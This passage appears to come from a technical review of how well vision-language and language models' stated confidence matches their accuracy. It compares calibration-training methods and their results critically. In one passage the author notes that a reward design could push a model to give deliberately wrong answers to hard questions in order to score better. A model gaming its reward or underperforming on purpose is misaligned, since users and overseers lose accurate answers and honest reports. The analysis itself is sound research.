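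This is likely because token probability measures how strongly the model prefers its answer to the alternatives, and the model can still strongly prefer one of four names when the image is dark and noisy. The cat-and-dog classifier had the same problem with the airplane. Averaging over tokens may have made the problem worse, because once the model starts writing a dish's name, the remaining tokens are nearly certain. The probability of the first token alone might have fallen further, but Ferdous doesn't report it.

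Even averaged over many answers, SmolVLM's confidence didn't reliably show when the model was making more errors. Its average confidence was 90.5% under severe glare, where it was right 74% of the time, and 90.1% under severe resampling, where it was right 92% of the time. An operator could have detected trouble under severe low light, where average confidence was 83.8%, the lowest in any condition.

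Correcting Qwen2-VL's stated confidence using clean images made its calibration worse in severe low light. Ferdous fitted a temperature that stretches or compresses all the confidences, as in the softmax. On clean images, the model stated about 90% confidence but was right 99% of the time, so the correction raised its confidence and reduced the ECE from 9.0 points to 0.2. In severe low light, the same correction raised the stated confidence from 87% to about 98% and the ECE from 65.0 points to 75.6. Ferdous attributes this to the lack of information in a nearly constant signal. The more direct reason is that he fitted the correction where the model was underconfident and applied it where the model was badly overconfident.

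He recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model. This is easy for darkness, since software can measure brightness directly, but it doesn't help with kinds of shift that nobody thought to check for.

### Between the hidden states and the words

The results under moderate degradation suggest that models hold some information about their errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. Research on where this information is lost mostly concerns text-only language models, so the findings may not apply to images.

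In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions. The model stated 87% confidence on average but was right about 35% of the time. They propose that its hidden states contain a weak confidence signal that the last layers fail to turn into a suitable number.

To see where this happens, they applied the model's final step, which turns hidden states into token probabilities, to earlier layers. This technique, called a *logit lens*, shows which confidence number is most probable at each layer. In the original model, most of the probability ended up on high numbers for both right and wrong answers. After training that rewarded accurate confidence (the subject of the next section), the late layers shifted probability toward low numbers for many wrong answers. The hidden states at the position of the confidence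 number kept almost the same overall structure, and the training changed the output mainly at the number itself.

This fits the idea that training improved the use of an existing signal, but a measure of overall structure could miss a small change that matters for confidence. A detector that used the untrained model's hidden states gives more direct evidence. It flagged 70% of the answers, and 89% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 73% of all answers. So the hidden states contained some information about errors, but not much.

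Guo and colleagues also replaced single hidden states to see which ones mattered. Replacing the hidden state at the confidence number changed almost nothing, while replacing one at a random point in the reasoning changed much more. The model seems to form its confidence throughout the reasoning and only write it out at the end. Guo and colleagues treat this evidence as suggestive because each test changed the state of only one token.

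Other text studies trace more closely how models arrive at their stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that information from the answer's tokens collects at the line break after the answer, and that the model passes it on to the place where it writes its confidence. Shifting the hidden state just before the answer had no effect on the stated number, which suggests that the number comes from an assessment of the finished answer, not from the probabilities that produced it. This would explain why stated and token confidence can differ. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small set of connected components that inflates stated confidence, and reports that intervening on it substantially improves calibration. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls the problem a readout failure. It cites a finding by Miao and Ungar (2026) that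 the internal signal and the stated one lie in unrelated directions in the hidden states, so one can change without the other.

But the information a model holds and doesn't state may not be very useful. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 59%, compared with 62% for a calibrated confidence score. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and the stated confidence ranked forecasts about equally well, at 75.6% and 75.8%. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 4.4 points compared with 9.3 for the stated confidence, but rescaling the stated numbers using forecasts with known outcomes might have achieved much of that improvement.

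*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measures how much hidden states improve a detector that already uses everything available from the output. They added about 0.4 points of AUROC on open-ended questions and 3.9 on multiple-choice ones. A probe that easily beats stated confidence may therefore add little to token probabilities and other output signals.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) has some evidence on images from Qwen3-VL-8B, which stated one confidence for its perception of the image and another for its reasoning. In roughly two-thirds of cases, the distribution of its perception confidence barely changed when parts of the written reasoning varied. The perception confidence apparently depended little on the model's own description of the image, and calibration training slightly reduced that dependence.

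### Models that can tell, but answer anyway

He and Chen tested vision-language models on questions that can't be answered from a photograph. They built a benchmark of 1,852 questions, half of them unanswerable, and removed those whose wording gave the answer away. They took the average hidden state for answerable questions and the average for unanswerable ones, and scored each new question by its position along the line between them. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the score separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 90%, even when the prompt contained only the image and the question.

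The written answers rarely reflected this. On average, eight open-source models declined to answer only 11% of the unanswerable questions, and three proprietary models only 16%. When He and Chen asked directly whether the question was answerable, the open-source models correctly answered no for 78% of the unanswerable questions and the proprietary models for 95%. Asking directly therefore recovers much of the information without access to hidden states, but it also led the proprietary models to call 32% of the answerable questions unanswerable.

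Probes also have trouble with unfamiliar data, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to catch unexpected inputs. One kind, from *The First to Know* (2024), uses the model's token scores and had worked consistently for seven vision-language models. It reached an AUROC of 90.7% on He and Chen's benchmark but only 57.1% on *TUBench* and 55.6% on UNK-VQA.

### Could internal signals detect OOD images?

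A limited search found no study that used the hidden states or token probabilities of a generative vision-language model on a test like that of Kim and colleagues. *VideoICL* (2024) has the closest comparison between such signals and asking the model, using unfamiliar kinds of video. Its method gives the model new sets of examples until the model is confident enough to answer. Token probability worked best for deciding when to stop, a probe came close and asking the model was worst. However, the test put asking at a disadvantage because the model had to say yes or no before it had written an answer. The test also measured whether the final answers improved, not whether the model could detect OOD videos.

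*LogicQA* (2025) uses token probabilities as an anomaly score for images. The model answers questions whose correct answer is "yes" if the image is normal. In a test on 50 normal images per class, the probabilities of its correct "yes" answers were consistently high, while those of its mistaken "no" answers varied widely in some classes. This supports using token probability to find mistakes, but the test included no abnormal images, so it doesn't show that the score detects them.

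A third approach measures how far an image's hidden features $z$ lie from the average $\mu$ of the training features, allowing for their usual spread $\Sigma$:

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}$$

*Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) computes this distance in PaliGemma, a generative vision-language model, but only averages it over each test set to measure how far the set has shifted. An operator could also use the distance for single images.

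Similar methods exist for other kinds of model. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) chooses among CLIP's intermediate layers for OOD detection. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) does the same for a medical CLIP-type model, where the most useful layers depend on the type of scan. *AP-OOD* (2026) detects unfamiliar texts from a language model's token representations.

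These methods are harder to apply to an LVLM that is given a list of classes. The caracal was OOD only because the list left it out, so image features alone can't show whether an input is OOD. A detector would have to use a hidden state from after the model has processed both the image and the list. It could also compare the probability of *none of these classes* with that of the best listed name. This comparison would give graded scores, whereas most of the stated scores were 0 or 100. However, the low-light results suggest that a model can also give a wrong answer a high probability.

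### Who can use these signals

Operators of commercial models often can't use internal signals. Ferdous notes that Borszukovszki and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, but had to rely on stated confidence because they had no access to token probabilities. Dang and colleagues, however, did obtain token confidence for GPT-4o. Hidden states are harder to get. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) avoids them because many models don't expose them and because using them can take substantial resources even in open models.

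Results from two models with 2 billion parameters are also weak evidence about frontier systems, and Ferdous lists the effect of size as an open question. In Dang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's token confidence ranked its answers better than its stated confidence did, so the gap isn't limited to small models. But models that reason at length before answering may be different, because their reasoning has usually settled on an answer before they write it. The final answer's tokens could then have probabilities near 100% whether or not the reasoning was sound.

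## Can training make stated confidence reliable?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence much closer to its accuracy, at least on questions like those in its training data. It is less clear that the trained models check their own answers before stating a number. The main studies also don't test whether the training helps with out-of-distribution images.

### Why a reward for right answers alone doesn't teach doubt

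Many recent models learn partly through reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. In the simplest version, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Stated confidence doesn't affect this reward, so a model that states 99% confidence in every guess earns as much as one that gives the same answers but says it is guessing. Guessing also earns more than declining to answer, since a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

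In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, in this way on maths problems. Its accuracy on maths tests rose from 59.3% to 64.2%, but its ECE fell only from 34.4 points to 31.5. On other kinds of text questions, its ECE rose from 46.9 points to 51.5.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty based on the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. If the model states a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is $(c - z)^2$. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The expected penalties for stating 0.6 and 0.95 are

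$$0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$$

$$0.6 \times 0.05^2 + 0.4 \times 0.95^2 = 0.3625$$

Stating 0.95 almost eliminates the penalty when the answer is right, but the added penalty when it is wrong outweighs this reduction. In general, if the model states confidence $c$ and its chance of being right is $p$, the expected penalty is $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$. The stated confidence affects only the second term, which is zero only when $c = p$, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by stating its true chance of being right.

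The Brier penalty can't be the whole reward, because a model could avoid it entirely by always answering wrongly and stating 0. RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues (2025), combines it with the reward for being right:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

A model that states its true chance $p$ of being correct then gets an average reward of $p^2$, so more accurate answers always increase that reward. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell to 14.5 points on the maths tests and 31.2 on the other questions.

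ConfTuner, by Yibo Li and colleagues (2025), also uses the Brier score but doesn't need reinforcement learning. It directly adjusts the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible confidence numbers. When *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* tested ConfTuner versions of Qwen3-VL, only about three-quarters of the replies were complete and valid.

### One confidence for seeing, another for reasoning

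RLCR and ConfTuner train a model to state a single confidence for its whole answer. With images, that number covers both the risk of misreading the image and the risk of reasoning incorrectly, and a model can misread a diagram but reason correctly from the misreading. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) therefore trains the model to describe the image, then reason, and finally state one confidence from 0 to 10 for the description and another for the reasoning.

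They join the two confidences, rescaled to between 0 and 1, by their harmonic mean. For a visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9, this is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 + 0.9} = 0.45$$

The ordinary average would be 0.6, which seems too high for an answer that depends on a doubtful reading of the image. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the harmonic mean gave an ECE of 9.8 points, compared with 14.5 for the ordinary average. Xiao and colleagues didn't try the product, 0.27, which would be the chance that both parts are right if their errors were independent.

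The reward has three parts. A right answer earns 1, and a Brier penalty with a weight of 2 applies to the combined confidence. The third part, with a weight of 0.4, penalises the gap between the visual confidence and an estimate of how well the model processed the image. The reasoning confidence has no target of its own, so training adjusts it only through the combined confidence.

The training data don't say whether each image description is correct, so Xiao and colleagues estimate visual certainty from the model's token probabilities. They hide 80% of the image and measure how much the probabilities for the description change, which gives a divergence $D$. If $D$ is small, the model was probably relying on what such pictures usually show. They also measure the entropy $H$ of the probabilities, which is high when the model is torn between several words. The visual certainty is

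$$S = \log D - \log H$$

They tested $S$ on 1,500 descriptions that Gemini 3 Pro had judged right or wrong. It separated them with an AUROC of 74.6%, which makes it useful but far from a reliable label. Before using $S$ in the reward, they standardise it within each training batch and rescale it to between 0 and 1, so a typical description gets a target of about 0.5 regardless of how accurately the model perceives images. The target therefore ranks descriptions better than it estimates the chance that one is correct. The much heavier penalty on the combined confidence probably keeps the final number close to actual accuracy.

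That heavy weight could encourage a model to give deliberately wrong answers to hard questions. Ignoring the visual part, a model that states its true chance $p$ of being correct gets an average reward of $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. Giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating 0 would get a reward of 0, which is higher. Accuracy rose on every benchmark, so the model doesn't seem to have learned to do this, but RLCR's equal weights remove the incentive.

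### What VL-Calibration improved

Xiao and colleagues trained the models on 12,000 questions and tested them on thirteen benchmarks, mostly of visual maths and logic. The table gives averages in percent and includes RLCR, the strongest of the other methods they tried.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | none added | 51.6 | 52.4 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | RLCR | 70.4 | 69.4 | 16.7 |
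| Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration | 72.7 | 76.3 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | none added | 61.0 | 55.3 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | RLCR | 73.1 | 67.0 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VL-Calibration | 76.1 | 76.4 | 7.1 |

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reached an ECE of 8.2 points with the same method. On InternVL3.5-4B, a model from a different family, VL-Calibration's ECE was 10.3 points, compared with 20.9 for RLCR.

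The rise in AUROC may matter most to an operator, because rescaling alone couldn't have produced it. Much of the fall in ECE also came from better answers. Before training, the 4B model's average confidence was at most about 94%, the sum of its accuracy and ECE. If it had kept stating 94% while its accuracy rose to 72.7%, the gap between the two would have shrunk to about 21 points.

The starting ECE may also be too high. On one geometry benchmark, Geo3K, the untrained 4B model has a published accuracy of 51.4%, an AUROC of 50.4% and an ECE of 77.3 points. These figures are hard to reconcile. An AUROC near 50% suggests that confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right. If so, about half the answers are right at every confidence level, and the ECE can't be much more than 51 points. For the untrained 8B model, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* reports an ECE of 27.5 points in its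 own test on ten of the benchmarks, while Xiao and colleagues' figures for those ten average 40.2. Different prompts may explain the difference. A fall from 27.5 to about 8 would still be large.

Splitting the confidence in two didn't help by itself. When Xiao and colleagues added only the split to RLCR, the 4B model's ECE fell only from 16.7 to 16.4 points, and its AUROC got slightly worse. Adding the visual target brought the ECE down to 12.1 points. The rest of the gain came from an adjustment that penalises words with low visual certainty a little more when the answer is wrong.

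Xiao and colleagues also claim that the method generalises out of distribution, by which they mean to other benchmarks. On A-OKVQA, a set of common-sense questions about photographs, the 4B model's ECE fell from 2.2 points before training to 1.7 after, while the 8B model's rose from 5.7 to 5.9. They report the 4B result as a fall from 11.2 points, but that figure is the competing method's ECE.

On unseen questions from the same collection as the training data, the 4B model's ECE was only 2.6 points. On MMMU-Pro, the expert-level benchmark, it was still 33.5. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* adds two broader tests of visual reasoning, MM-Vet and GQA:

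| Model and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, MM-Vet | 31.7 | 35.2 | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| 4B, GQA | 20.0 | 22.3 | 62.4 | 61.4 |
| 8B, MM-Vet | 40.5 | 34.4 | 62.9 | 62.7 |
| 8B, GQA | 33.8 | 24.6 | 61.0 | 60.0 |

The training made the smaller model's calibration slightly worse on both tests, and neither model became noticeably better at ranking its answers. An operator whose images and questions look nothing like visual maths problems shouldn't expect an ECE of 7 or 10 points.

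### Training on damaged copies of the image

Another approach starts from the problem Ferdous found with dark photographs, where accuracy collapsed but confidence hardly changed. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern when they gradually added noise to the parts of an image that contained the evidence for the answer. (The two lead researchers also led the medical study described earlier.) The team measured internal confidence, averaged over all the tokens in the reply, so the results apply only indirectly to stated confidence.

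The training uses 1,936 questions, each with the original image and a copy in which noise covers the important regions. One part of the reward is larger when the model is more confident about the original than about the noisy copy. Another part adds the model's confidence to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong.

This second part resembles the Brier penalty but doesn't teach calibration. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12 on average, while stating 0.95 earns 0.19. The best policy is to state full confidence whenever the chance is above one half and zero confidence whenever it is below. That may still separate likely from unlikely answers.

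The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Math-Vision, a set of competition maths problems with pictures, fit this. After training, the model's confidence responded more to image damage but was not much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. When the image was noisy, partly hidden, pixelated or seen from a changed viewpoint, confidence fell several times as far as it had before training. But on the original images, ECE fell only from 64.6 to 62.2 points, and AUROC rose only from 54.8% to 59.4%. On the four kinds of damaged image, AUROC rose by at most about 2.5 points.

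Du and colleagues report a much larger gain in accuracy on Math-Vision, from 23.0% to 42.4%, but most of it came from a procedure that collects several answers per question, weights them by confidence, and has Gemini 2.5 Pro vote on them and criticise them. That procedure reached 38.0% without the training, while the trained model alone reached 26.4%.

### Does the model look at its own reasoning?

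A model can achieve a low ECE without checking any of its answers. In a hypothetical test, half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. If it states 80% confidence on every easy question and 40% on every hard one, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 71%, not far below VL-Calibration's 76%. But it states the same confidence on a hard question whether its answer is right or wrong.

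*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* tests for this by changing the text that a model reads before it states its confidence. For each question, a large model given the right answer writes a correct image description and correct reasoning. A smaller model then changes one visual detail, such as a number or a colour, or inserts one error into the reasoning. In a third version, a simple rule changes the final answer. The score is how much higher the tested model's stated confidence is with the correct text than with an altered version. There are about 18,300 pairs of correct and altered text for each kind of error.

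A second score compares the model's confidence when it can see its own reasoning with its confidence when the researchers hide that reasoning and leave only the answer. The table gives both scores in points of confidence, averaged over ten benchmarks, with Xiao and colleagues' ECE figures for the same benchmarks.

| Model | ECE | Correct text minus altered text | Own reasoning visible minus hidden |
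|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 43.2 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| with VL-Calibration | 11.6 | 5.3 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.2 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| with VL-Calibration | 8.1 | 6.5 | −1.8 |

Training greatly reduced the ECE, but an error in the text still lowered confidence by only 5 to 7 points. The 4B model's small drop in this score is within the margin of error, so it is safer to conclude that training failed to improve the score than that it made it worse.

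Some of the errors are hard to detect, but that can't easily explain a score of 5. The typical change to a description affects under 2% of its words, and when another model compared the two versions side by side, it identified the wrong description only 75.5% of the time, roughly what it would score by detecting half of the errors and guessing on the rest. If the tested model also detected half of the errors and cut its confidence by 50 points each time, it would score 25.

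The second score is less convincing. A model should become more confident after reading sound reasoning and less confident after reading flawed reasoning, so one that does both could average close to zero. The paper treats a negative score as a sign that confidence is disconnected from the reasoning, but a model that used its reasoning to find mistakes could also score below zero.

The paper also examines what happens to confidence when the model writes "wait" or "let me recheck". VL-Calibration raised the share of the 4B model's replies containing such remarks from 22.5% to 57.2%, but confidence didn't consistently fall after them. This is suggestive at most, because catching a mistake is a good reason for confidence to rise.

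The previous section's test, which replaced parts of the written reasoning, has a similar weakness. For the 4B model, VL-Calibration raised from about 40% to over 80% the share of cases in which a new image description barely changed the stated confidence. However, the instructions asked for descriptions that were worded differently but still matched the image, and confidence should stay the same if both descriptions are correct.

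Confidence responded least to errors in the image description, for both model sizes and every training method shown. The paper doesn't establish why. One likely reason is that a model can often catch a wrong answer by comparing it with the preceding reasoning, while catching a wrong colour may require going back to the image. VL-Calibration's visual target doesn't directly reward that check. If the model confidently misreads a 6 as an 8, and the reading clearly depends on the image, $D$ is high and $H$ is low, so the target is also high. Xiao and colleagues reviewed 1,000 replies and found that misread or invented visual details were the main cause of confident mistakes after training.

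### Numbers the model never tries

Reinforcement learning also has trouble teaching a model to state confidence levels it rarely uses. Wang and colleagues call the distribution of a model's stated confidences before this training the *confidence prior*. On text-only maths questions, all three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, and they gave high confidence to wrong answers too.

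The model learns from the answers it happens to write. If it almost never states 60%, it rarely discovers that 60% would have earned more than 95%. Wang and colleagues show that the push toward a given number is

$$\pi_i (u_i - J)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states number $i$, $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it, and $J$ is the average reward over all the numbers it might state. Take the earlier answer with a 60% chance of being right, and a model that states 0.95 in 98% of its attempts and 0.6 in the other 2%. The push toward 0.6 is 0.02 × (−0.24 + 0.36) = 0.0024. If the model started by stating each number half the time, the push would be about 0.031, or 13 times as strong.

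After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still used few distinct numbers to state its confidence. It was right 39.1% less often on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. On Wang and colleagues' own maths tests, RLCR did improve how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, raising the AUROC from 71.9% to 82.4%. Their claim that the training only moves probability among a few frequently used numbers, without teaching the model to tell right answers from wrong ones, is therefore too strong.

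Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They collect 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence. The target for a right answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100%, and the target for a wrong answer is halfway between the success rate and 0%. If the success rate is 60%, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. The model is then trained on equal numbers of examples for each target. It learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones, so it doesn't learn to copy mistakes.

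Adding this step before RLCR lowered ECE from 14.5 points to 8.6 on the maths tests and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other kinds of questions. AUROC on those other questions rose only from 69.4% to 71.3%. Wang and colleagues call these other questions out-of-distribution, but they are text-only questions about general knowledge and reading. The stated confidence of vision-language models also clusters near the top of the scale, so they may well have the same problem, but this would need to be tested separately.

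### Has any of this helped with OOD images?

None of these studies tests a model on images that fit none of the listed classes. The closest test in *VL-Calibration* removes the image altogether and leaves only a maths question that depends on it:

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Average confidence with the image (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| no added training | 92.6 | 69.8 |
| RLCR | 93.7 | 53.2 |
| VL-Calibration | 83.4 | 21.8 |

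This improvement is useful if uploads sometimes fail. But a missing image is about the most obvious problem an input can have, and the averages don't show how many of these questions still got high confidence.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EmoCaliber*, come closer to testing unfamiliar images. They train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name the emotion in a picture and state its confidence. As with CalibSFT, the model practises stating confidence before reinforcement learning begins. During this practice, a nearly right emotion, such as contentment for a picture labelled amusement, gets a higher confidence target than anger would. The tests include three image collections left out of training, among them abstract paintings and artistic photographs. Wu and colleagues report better confidence estimates than existing methods across the whole benchmark. However, each of these pictures still has a right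 answer among the emotions on offer, so the tests don't cover images that the model should reject.

VL-Calibration's visual confidence may not help with rejection. InternVL2-26B described the caracal accurately, and a model that sees an animal clearly should have high visual confidence. Its doubt should appear in the other confidence score, which covers the step from the description to the list of classes. But the training questions have known right answers, so the model gets little or no practice in concluding that nothing on the list fits. Calling a yellowhammer a goldfinch is a different kind of mistake because the model may have misperceived the bird itself, and stated confidence responded least to errors in the image description.
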